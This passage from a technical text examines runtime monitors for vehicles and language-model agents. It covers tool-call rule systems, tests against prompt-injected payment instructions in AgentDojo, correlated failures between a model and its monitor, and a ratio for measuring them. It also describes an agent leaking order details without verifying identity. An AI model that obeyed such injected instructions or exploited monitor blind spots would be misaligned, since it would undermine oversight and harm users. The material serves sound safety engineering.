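With invented values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 m, the detector is certain to find a half-metre-tall obstacle from (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.02 = 20 m away. With the same brakes and reaction time as before, the vehicle can stop within 20 m only at speeds up to about 12.8 m/s. At 15 m/s, the guarantee covers only obstacles at least 0.625 m tall.

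The speed limit depends on the smallest obstacle the designer intends to protect against. Choosing that obstacle is a decision about acceptable harm, and the designer should state it openly, because a reader of the safety argument can't infer it from the speed limit alone.

### Checking that the proof still applies

The stopping distance of 26.25 m assumes braking of 6 m/s², which a wet road may not allow. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, addresses such assumptions. It starts from a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings, and a proof that the controller is safe in that model. It then uses the model to derive an arithmetic condition on successive measurements. As long as the condition holds, the measurements are consistent with the model and the proof applies. If it fails, the fallback takes over.

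In the example, full braking should reduce the speed by at least 3 m/s every half second, a deceleration of 6 m/s². If the vehicle brakes fully but slows only from 15 to 13 m/s in half a second, the condition fails because the real deceleration is 4 m/s².

This becomes apparent only during an emergency stop, when the vehicle has 18.75 m left for braking but now needs about 28 m, so it will hit the obstacle at almost 9 m/s. ModelPlex can also check a control decision before the vehicle carries it out. That exposes a faulty controller in time, but a slippery road shows up only in measurements. Gentle braking earlier in the trip would not have revealed the limit of the tyres' grip either. The designer therefore needs an earlier signal, such as a rain sensor, or a more cautious assumption. Assuming a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² from the start would have set the threshold at 35.6 m.

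Rules for software depend on assumptions too. If the database monitor identifies people by the payment provider's customer number, it assumes that the provider never gives one number to two people. A separate check could raise an alarm whenever one number appears with two dates of birth.

### Rules on an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this e-mail" that the surrounding program carries out. A monitor can check each request before the program carries it out. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a rule language for such monitors. Each rule names a trigger, a check and a response. One example rule applies before any money transfer (the trigger). If the recipient is not a verified family member (the check), the program asks the user to confirm (the response). Other responses are to stop, run a prepared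 action or have the model reconsider. Evaluating the checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested 25 rules on 750 dangerous instructions to a coding agent and reported that the rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe executions. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. Two categories account for 58 of the misses, and in those the agent's code lacked the flaw the instruction had asked for. Without those categories, the share is 91%. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the category for side channels, which leak secrets indirectly, for instance through timing. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. They had written the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of its risks, so the test measures protection against dangers that were already listed.

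OpenAI's o1, a language model, also wrote rules, which caught 87% of the risky code in cases it had not seen. Some misses came from lists that were too short. For example, a rule against deleting critical configuration files matched the files in the examples but not similar ones. For a self-driving vehicle, o1 wrote a rule that brakes suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. With the brakes and reaction time used above, that rule prevents a collision only below about 5.3 m/s, or 19 km/h. Anyone who accepts machine-written rules has to redo this kind of calculation for each threshold.

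### Harm spread over several permitted calls

A rule that checks one call at a time misses harm that builds up over many calls. Suppose the company lets the database agent export up to 100 customer records at once. In one afternoon, the agent makes 80 exports of 100 records each, all within the limit, and exports 8,000 customers' details in total. A rule that limits the total number of records exported over the past day would stop this.

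A monitor may also need to check the sequence of an agent's calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent whose policy was to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test, the agent revealed the details of an order without doing so. Looking up an order is a normal call, and it was wrong here only because the agent had not made the call to check identity first.

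Their system, Agent-C, compares every proposed call with the earlier calls and with the shop's own data, such as who owns the order. If the call would break a rule, the model has to generate another. On ordinary retail and airline tasks with three open models, agents under Agent-C complied with the policies in every run, compared with 65–86% of runs under AgentSpec. Agent-C blocks any call that breaks the formal rules, and the researchers measured compliance with those same policies. The perfect score is therefore evidence that the enforcement works, but it doesn't show whether the policies were complete.

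*AgentLTL* (2026), another system for checking sequences of calls, describes AgentSpec as applying its rules step by step, with little reasoning over longer traces. This is broadly fair, though Kekatos and colleagues note that some AgentSpec rules take history into account.

Sometimes even the sequence of calls in an attack looks normal. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The runs differ in where the account number comes from. In the legitimate run, the agent pays a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's account number appears among the past transactions. In the other, an attacker's e-mail tells the agent to pay an account that appears nowhere else.

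To measure how well rules handle such cases, Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers plant instructions in what an agent reads. They first tried five general rules requiring approval before risky actions, such as payments and deletions. These rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

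The false alarms occurred because the user in AgentDojo sends one message and the agent then works alone. Nobody can approve anything along the way, so the rules flagged every payment. In τ-bench, another test, where the agent converses with a customer, the agent received explicit permission before changing any data in 52.5% of runs. An approval rule therefore needs an interface with a step where a person can approve.

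A rule that flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier records did better than one that flagged all unapproved payments. It cut false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, though detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs with various models, the more specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. Because attackers can write some of what an agent reads, the monitor should accept a payee as known only if the name came back from a lookup the agent itself made.

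The five general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52% of successful attacks, at that call in 18%, and never in 30%. An alarm at the final call comes in time to stop it only if the program holds the call until the monitor has checked it.

### Goals nobody wrote down

Some harm cannot be detected from the pattern of calls. Kekatos and colleagues also applied their general rules to R-Judge, a collection of 571 labelled records of agent behaviour. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than chance. In most of the unsafe records, the harm lay in the content of the text, such as private information or bad advice. Judging content generally requires a learned monitor, which may make mistakes in the same cases as the model.

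In other cases the harm is visible but nobody thought to forbid it. Before the Keller merge, no one at the company had considered that two people might share a name, so the merge broke no rule.

Designers can reduce this problem by listing what they permit instead of what they forbid. One of Wang and colleagues' rules for a household robot lets it pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. That rule prevented 96 of 250 dangerous tasks, and it would also keep the robot from pouring liquid onto an appliance that nobody had thought of, because the appliance would not be on the list. The o1 rule about configuration files failed because it listed what was forbidden. A list of permissions does stop the robot from watering a plant that someone forgot to include, but that is usually the less serious mistake.

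### What to write down for each condition

A rule such as "watch for suspicious merges" is too vague to build or test. For each condition, the designer needs to state the assumption it rests on, the signal the monitor reads, the threshold for an alarm, the response, and the deadline for that response to take effect. The database figures below are invented.

| Condition | Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response | Deadline |
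|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | Brakes achieve 6 m/s²; the obstacle is tall enough for the detector | LiDAR distance and wheel speed | 26.25 m at 15 m/s, plus a margin for the sensor | Full braking | Braking starts within 0.5 s |
| Merge of two customers | The payment provider gives each person one number | The number on each record | The numbers differ | Hold the merge for a clerk | Before the database runs the command |
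| Bulk export | Ordinary work needs few records | Records exported in the past 24 hours | More than 500 | Refuse the export and alert staff | Before the data leave the server |
| Unanswered complaint | A clerk can reply within four hours | Age of the oldest open complaint | 20 hours | Pass it to a clerk | Reply goes out within 24 hours |

The deadline has to include the time for detection, decision and action. In the Keller case, the alarm came four minutes after the invoice had gone out. A rule that holds the command before it runs would have prevented the wrong invoice and kept the merged record out of every checkpoint. It would also hold some correct merges, since one person may have registered twice with the payment provider.

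### How much needless stopping costs

A common objection to rule-based guards is that cautious rules stop the system so often that people switch them off, and for some rules the measurements support this. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five general rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. Even the overall false-alarm rate of 29.3% is unworkable when attacks are rare. If, for illustration, one run in 1,000 were an attack, staff would have to review about 420 false alarms for every real alarm. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using these rules to sort runs for human review, not to block them.

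In the driving simulations, caution also made Perception Simplex stop short on nine of the ten routes past an obstacle in the next lane. It finished the other route in 15.3 seconds, while the learned model alone averaged 10.5, partly because the learned model drove faster than the proven speed limit.

Elsewhere, enforcing rules did little harm to task performance. With Wang and colleagues' rules in place, the household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Performance mostly improved with Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on airline tasks. These gains should be discounted somewhat, because Kamath and colleagues counted a task as complete only if the agent had also obeyed the policy, which penalises the unguarded agent twice for one violation. Agent-C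 also slowed the agent down. With the largest open model, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 unguarded.

How a system responds to an alarm probably explains much of the variation. Perception Simplex can only bring the vehicle to a full stop, whereas Agent-C has the model try again, so a blocked call often delays the task by a few seconds instead of ending it. Better information also helps, as the payee rule did, but strictness alone helps little. DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges the agent's output, cut the largest open model's success on retail tasks from 25.5% to 9.6%, and the agent still broke the policy in 23% of runs.

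Before a team lets a rule block commands, it can replay last month's recorded commands through the monitor and count how many good ones the rule would have stopped. The replay should include near misses. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), which studies agents that act on data that have since changed, uses paired scenarios to separate changes that make the action wrong from changes that do not matter. For the customer database, a suitable pair would be two records for one Maria Keller who has moved house, and two records for two different women with that name. A rule that holds both merges is detecting merges in general and not separating the wrong ones from the correct ones.

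## Measuring how often the monitor and the model fail together

A monitor can fail on the same inputs as the model even when the dependency graph shows no shared components. The classic evidence comes from ordinary software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

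### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs the versions in parallel and uses the majority answer. The reliability calculations behind it were based on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Under that assumption, if three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs, the majority answer would be wrong in only about three runs per million.

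Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program that reads simulated radar reflections and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that a shared set could not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

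Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would give about 127 such tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. One pair, written at different universities, failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

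The researchers found 45 faults in the code, and about half involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Two programs with this fault used different algorithms, so it caused 231 failures in one and 37 in the other. The first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. A shared mistake doesn't always cause so many joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding, but that fault made programs fail together on only eight tests.

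Knight and Leveson attributed both faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

The experiment covered one problem, with short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. A program counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, although only the launch decision would matter in use. In some of the 1,255 joint failures, two programs may therefore have got different intermediate results wrong. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper claimed only that several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, though they may still be better than one.

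### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) summarises an explanation of why programs fail together, which Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program is evidence that the input was hard.

Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the probability that a program written for the task gets that input wrong. If two people write programs separately, both programs get the input wrong with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²], where E stands for the average. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

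joint failure = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the figure we would expect if failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Separate development by the same kind of people using the same methods therefore achieves independence at best, and usually falls short of it.

Suppose 90% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.001 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.1.

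- Failure rate of one program: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109
- Joint failure rate if failures were independent: 0.0109² ≈ 0.00012
- Actual joint failure rate: 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010

The two programs fail together about 8.4 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When the first program fails, there is a 92% chance that the input was hard, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 1.1% to 9.2%. This calculation doesn't involve a shared library, sensor or programmer, so a dependency graph would not have revealed the correlation.

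In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs built by different methods, which can find different inputs hard. If θ<sub>A</sub> is the difficulty for the first method and θ<sub>B</sub> the difficulty for the second, then

joint failure = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] × E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If the second method has the same pattern of difficulty as before, but its hard 10% of inputs are easy for the first method, the joint failure rate drops to about 0.00002, less than a fifth of the rate under independence.

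The database agent can confuse people who share a name, and a monitor that matches people by the payment provider's customer number can confuse relatives who pay through one account. These groups overlap very little, although a mother and daughter who are both called Maria Keller and share an account would cause both to fail. A monitor that compared names, as the agent does, would probably miss many more of the agent's errors, even if it came from a different supplier.

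The model shows what to look for in a monitor but does not give the joint failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby note that designers typically don't know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish the rate either when reliability is very high. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both should fail together about once in 10 billion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to check that.

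### A bound for a monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid estimating the covariance by asking instead how likely the monitor is to have any fault that could make it miss a dangerous failure. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, which nobody could plausibly claim is free of faults. The other is hard-wired and simple enough for that claim to be believable.

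Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the main system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

1. A perfect monitor never fails, so both can fail only if the main system fails and the monitor is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect monitor, namely that it fails every time the main system does.
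3. The monitor's imperfection is a fixed property of its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. Knowing that the monitor is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether the main system will fail on this particular demand.
4. The two probabilities can be multiplied, so joint failure is at most p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

A hard input can make two programs fail at the same time. Step 3 removes this problem because whether a monitor's design is imperfect does not depend on the input.

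If the main system fails on 0.001 of demands and the monitor has a 0.01 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.00001. Engineers can establish the first number by testing the main system on demands that occur as often as in real use. The second is a judgement they can support with a formal specification, a proof that the code meets it, and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby then add an allowance for causes common to both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. They suggest 0.00001, which brings the total to about 0.00002. The allowance is half of that, so making either system more reliable could at best halve the total.

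The bound holds only if the two systems share very little machinery or the designer adds in the failure rate of whatever they share. If the monitor fails even once in the final tests, it isn't perfect, and the designer has to replace it rather than patch it. Perfection is also judged against the safety properties that matter, so proving that the monitor meets a flawed specification doesn't establish it.

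Finally, an assessor's doubts about the two numbers may be linked, because failures in the main system might suggest that both its developers and the monitor's misread the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for this from Littlewood and Povyakalo, who return to the bound in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (2013). The rule is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p<sub>A</sub> is below 0.0001 and 90% confident of the same for p<sub>B</sub> can be 85% confident that joint failures are rarer than one in 100 million.

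Littlewood and Rushby describe two aircraft incidents in which a perfect monitor would not have helped. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor took roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The roll rates were real, and the monitor worked as specified. On an Airbus A340 in 2005, two engines stopped for lack of fuel although there was plenty in other tanks. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. The designers probably added that condition to avoid false alarms, but it made the monitor depend on the system it was checking.

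The bound suits a small monitor that checks a proven rule, such as the one on unapproved deletions, provided the claim of perfection also covers the software that translates commands into events. It doesn't help with a learned monitor, because enough testing will find a case the monitor misses, so p<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the bound equals the main system's own failure rate.

The learned monitor's miss rate, say 2%, can't be used in place of p<sub>B</sub>, because it describes individual inputs, some of which are harder than others, so the covariance has to be included again. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues likewise limit the simple product to special cases in which the second channel is simple enough that it may be perfect, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

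### Learned monitors in a landing test

Designers use learned monitors because some failures have no rule to check. For example, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors for machine-learning models into three kinds and tests one of each on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

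- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the system is being used as its designers intended. Here it compared the aircraft's position and attitude with a permitted range, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees. It is usually a set of written rules, but it belongs in the comparison because it guards the same model.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. This one measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are), and rejected images with extreme values.
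- A model-behaviour monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the model or in its output, such as low confidence. This one recorded the range of internal values that accompanied correct detections in training, and rejected detections outside that range.

The researchers trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, outlined it too loosely, or reported one that was not there.

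They scored the monitors with three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). In this test, hazard removed is the share of all images that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected. Hazard left is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability lost is the share that the model got right and the monitor rejected. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures by division.

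| Monitors in use | Hazard removed | Hazard left | Availability lost | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model behaviour | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
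| Operating conditions and model behaviour | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| Unfamiliar inputs and model behaviour | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other. Together they cut the hazard by about half, which is nearly the sum of the reductions each achieves alone.

The results in the last two columns are less encouraging. The operating-conditions monitor rejected 23% of the images the model got wrong and 20% of those it got right, so its alarms were only weakly related to the model's errors. The unfamiliar-input monitor did no better. The three monitors together rejected 41% of the images and removed 0.097 of hazard, but rejecting 41% at random would have removed 0.082. The model was wrong on 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% when no monitor was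 running.

The operating-conditions monitor uses position sensors rather than the image, so by most structural tests it is the most independent of the three. But independence alone doesn't make a monitor useful, since alarms raised at random would also be independent of the model's errors. A good monitor has to raise alarms more often when the model is wrong than when it is right, and only the model-behaviour monitor clearly did so on these images.

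The researchers then degraded the images, and whether that advantage lasted depended on the kind of damage. The model-behaviour monitor kept its lead when the images were too bright and under the heaviest fog, where it rejected 27% of the wrong images and 13% of the correct ones. Under blur the lead shrank and sometimes reversed, and under noise it reversed at every level. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images. At that level, the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image, including the few the model got right. The model-behaviour monitor rejected only 6% of the wrong images but 46% of the correct ones, which is worse than chance. Dario and colleagues explain that this kind of monitor depends on the model's own processing, so whatever disturbs the model also disturbs the monitor. There may also be a simpler reason. The monitor examines the internal values behind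 each runway the model reports, so it may have nothing to examine when the model misses the runway entirely.

The monitors missed some image damage that caused the model to fail. With medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, the model was wrong on 39% of images, and the two monitors together rejected only 29% of those errors. The blur evidently did not change the brightness, saturation, edges or entropy enough to look unusual.

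The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and better ones exist. They conclude that these monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use. Designers can still use their order of checks, screening out unfamiliar images first and applying the model-behaviour monitor only to the rest. Designers should also compute the last two columns for any monitor they are offered, because a supplier can reduce the remaining hazard to any level by rejecting more inputs.

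### Further training changes the monitor's coverage

An accurate measurement of a monitor's coverage can go out of date even if the monitor doesn't change. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied what happens to a fixed monitor when engineers keep training the system it guards.

A monitor's coverage, the share of dangers it catches, depends on the mix of dangers, and training the learned driver changes that mix. This is why a simple safety argument that car makers would like to use fails. In that argument, they measure coverage once, and after each update they measure only how often the driver gets into danger. They then multiply that rate by the share of dangers the monitor misses to get the accident rate.

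Suppose a learned driver gets into danger 100 times per million kilometres. The monitor always handles 90 of these situations, such as a stationary car ahead, and never handles the other 10, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a lorry. Its coverage is 90%, and the vehicle has 10 accidents. More training reduces the dangers the monitor can handle from 90 to 20 but leaves the other 10 unchanged. The driver is now much safer on its own, but the monitor's coverage has fallen to 67% and the vehicle still has 10 accidents. If the new driver also takes tight gaps more readily, and the dangers the monitor can't handle rise to 15, the vehicle has 15 accidents. By the company's argument, it would have had 3.5, which is the monitor's original 10% failure rate applied to all 35 dangers.

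Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a driving simulation. They saved the learned driver at several stages of training and ran every version through the same scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed each recorded trip with the monitor on and let it brake during the last two seconds before the crash. They used replays because an early false alarm in a new trip could have slowed the car, and it might then never have met the same danger.

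They found that improving the driver could make the monitor less effective. In some cases, extra training made the driver safer on its own but the vehicle as a whole less safe. The effect occurred even though the monitor used LiDAR, a different sensor from those the driver relied on.

Terrosi and colleagues call their vehicle primitive, and its training stopped early, so the study shows that the effect exists but not how large it would be in a commercial car. The setup also left out accidents that the monitor might cause, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking. But the reasoning applies to any guard that catches some kinds of failure better than others. If retraining stops the company's database agent from making crude mistakes, most of its remaining wrong merges may be ones the monitor cannot recognise.

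### When the monitor is another language model

Many agents now have a second language model supervising them, often one from a different company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether such models make different mistakes, but contains no experiment of its own.

In one study he describes, Javier Ron and colleagues (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents. Five agents, running 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of the same interceptor program. The versions often failed together, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson's students had made mistakes in geometry, so the source of common faults may differ between people and models. Diversity still helped, since voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

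Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of them brought less than half the improvement expected under independence. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. Neither study has been peer reviewed yet.

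These experiments compare models that do the same job. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) came closer to the case of one model guarding another. They measured how often two models make the same mistakes, after correcting for chance agreement, and found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. A stronger monitor may still miss fewer of the agent's mistakes than a weaker one, even if its errors are more like the agent's. The only way to find out is to test both monitors on the agent's own mistakes.

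Ghanem argues that buying the monitor from another vendor is weak protection because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base model. He cites a study in which nine models wrote 331,000 C programs. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. He has more confidence in tools that don't learn, such as a program that checks memory use, because they don't share a model's assumptions. But these tools detect only the faults they were built to detect.

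A monitor that reads the guarded model's written reasoning depends on that model for part of its evidence, so it can miss errors that the reasoning leaves out or presents as fact.

### Measuring the coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem proposes the coincident-failure ratio, which a team can measure for any pair of model and monitor. It is the monitor's miss rate on the model's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If the model and monitor fail independently, the ratio should be 1. A higher ratio means the monitor is worse at catching this model's flaws than others, and a ratio below 1 means it is better.

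Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are flawed and the monitor misses 10% of flaws that someone else planted. If the monitor and the model failed independently, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of outputs would be flawed and get past the monitor. If the monitor actually misses 40% of the model's own flaws, 2% get past, and the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected under independence is 4.

For the database agent, the measurement could go as follows, with invented figures that produce the same result.

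1. Choose one kind of flaw, here the merging of two different people, and define what counts as catching it in time. A monitor can be independent of the agent on one kind of flaw and not on another, so each kind needs its own ratio.
2. Take 2,000 merges at random from the agent's real work. Have clerks check every one against evidence such as a phone call to the customer, without seeing the monitor's verdict. They find 100 wrong merges, or 5%.
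3. Collect 200 wrong merges that the agent did not produce, along with similar merges that are correct.
4. Run the monitor on everything, with the settings it has in service. It misses 40 of the agent's 100 wrong merges and 20 of the 200 others. Its alarms on correct merges give the false-alarm rate.
5. Divide 40% by 10% to get a ratio of 4.

Examining only the merges that the monitor flagged would make the measurement worthless, because the sample would contain none of the flaws the monitor missed. Teams will want to do this anyway because Step 2 is expensive.

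The sample also has to be large. With the numbers above, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 2.5 to 6.5, so the monitor clearly does worse on the agent's flaws. If the clerks had found only 10 wrong merges, of which the monitor missed 4, and compared them with 20 others, of which it missed 2, the ratio would still be 4, but the interval would run from just under 1 to about 18, which is compatible with independence.

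The choice of flaws in step 3 can distort the result too. If a clerk invents crude examples, such as merging the records of a man in Leeds and a woman in Cardiff, the monitor will catch nearly all of them, and the ratio will be alarmingly high even if the monitor and agent have nothing in common. Real mistakes that clerks made before the company had an agent are a better source. The team can also run a second, different monitor on the same two collections. If its ratio is also near 4, the agent's flaws are probably just harder to detect, but if it is near 1, the first monitor probably shares something with the agent.

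A team should not choose a monitor by the ratio alone. A monitor that misses half of all flaws, whoever made them, has a perfect ratio of 1, yet in this example 2.5% of all outputs would be flawed and get past it. A monitor that misses 1% of planted flaws and 4% of the agent's own has a ratio of 4, but it is the better guard because that share falls to 0.2%. The system's safety depends on this share. The ratio measures how far off the team would have been if they had estimated the share by multiplying the two separate failure rates.

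Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes, which would also reveal the loss of coverage that Terrosi and colleagues found. He also advises keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly, since an attacker who knows them can work around them. The cases would also stop being a fair test if a developer tuned the monitor on them.

When the ratio is high, the team should examine the flaws the monitor missed. If 35 of the 40 missed merges involve people with the same name and town, the monitor is probably relying on the same rule as the agent. Giving the monitor the payment provider's customer number would address that, and the team could then check a new sample of merges to see whether the ratio has fallen.

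## Deciding what state to save, and when

A recovery mechanism keeps saving state until the monitor raises an alarm, so some of the saved copies may already be corrupted. But if it saves too little, a program that restarts from an old state can contradict output its users have already seen. *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) expresses these two problems as theorems and shows that some programs cannot avoid both at once.

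In generic recovery, the operating system saves and restores a program without knowing what its data mean. This approach aims to hide failures from users without help from the programmer.

### Saving enough to stay consistent

The theory treats a running program as a sequence of events and gives three kinds of event a special role.

- A visible event has an effect on the user, such as printing a line of text or sending an e-mail.
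- A non-deterministic event can turn out differently if the program runs it again, such as reading the clock or receiving a message.
- A commit event saves a process's state so that the process can restart from there.

Take a program that flips a coin and prints the result. Suppose it prints "heads" and then crashes. If it restarts from a state saved before the flip, it flips again and may print "tails". The user would then have seen both results, which no correct run would produce.

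Lowell and colleagues call recovery consistent if the sequence of outputs the user sees, ignoring repeats, could have come from a failure-free run. They allow repeats because guaranteeing that each output appears exactly once is very hard, and because users can probably overlook a duplicate. Allowing repeats is reasonable for a line on a screen but not for a payment.

A stop failure halts a program without damaging its state. By the Save-work theorem, recovery from such a failure is guaranteed to be consistent if and only if each process commits the result of every non-deterministic event before any visible event or commit that the result could influence. The coin program must therefore save its state after the flip and before it prints.

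The theorem covers commits as well as visible events because programs exchange messages. Suppose the database agent picks number 812 for a new customer and sends it to the billing program, which saves it. The agent crashes before saving its state, restarts and picks 813. The billing program's saved state now depends on a choice that the agent has lost and may never make again. *Theory and Practice of Failure Transparency* (Lowell, 1999) develops the formal theory behind these rules.

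In a language-model agent, the main non-deterministic event is usually the model's output. If an agent offers a customer a £20 refund, crashes, and then offers a £30 voucher instead, it has broken the Save-work rule. It should have saved the model's output before sending it.

Following the rule can add little overhead. In a session with the text editor nvi, saving to disk after every non-deterministic event took 7,958 checkpoints and slowed the editor by 43%. A second method logged the keystrokes, so that a restarted editor could replay them, and saved only before output that depended on something not in the log. It took three checkpoints and slowed the editor by 12%.

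### When a save makes recovery impossible

In a propagation failure, a fault corrupts a program's state and the program keeps running. Lowell and colleagues give the example of an overwritten pointer, a stored number that tells a program where in memory to find something. Because of a non-deterministic event, the program clears a block of memory, runs past its end and sets a nearby pointer to zero. It crashes later when it tries to use the pointer. Whether it can recover depends on when it last saved its state.

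- If it saved after overwriting the pointer, the saved state contains the zero, and the program crashes again.
- If it saved after the non-deterministic event but before overwriting the pointer, the saved pointer is intact. However, nothing between the save and the crash can turn out differently, so the program overwrites the pointer again.
- If it saved before the non-deterministic event, that event may turn out differently on the second run and the program may survive.

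In the second case, a checkpoint with no corrupted data in it is still useless.

Lowell and colleagues call a non-deterministic event fixed if it will probably have the same result after a restart. User input is fixed, since someone who typed a long address will type it again, and so is an attempt to write to a full disk. Events whose results can easily change are transient, such as the order in which messages arrive or the exact moment a user presses a key.

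They use this distinction in an algorithm that marks dangerous paths, the stretches of a run on which a save could prevent recovery. The algorithm starts from a diagram of every possible program state and every event that leads from one to another.

1. Mark every event that is a crash.
2. Mark an event if every event that can follow it is marked.
3. Mark an event if at least one event that can follow it is both marked and fixed non-deterministic.
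4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to mark.

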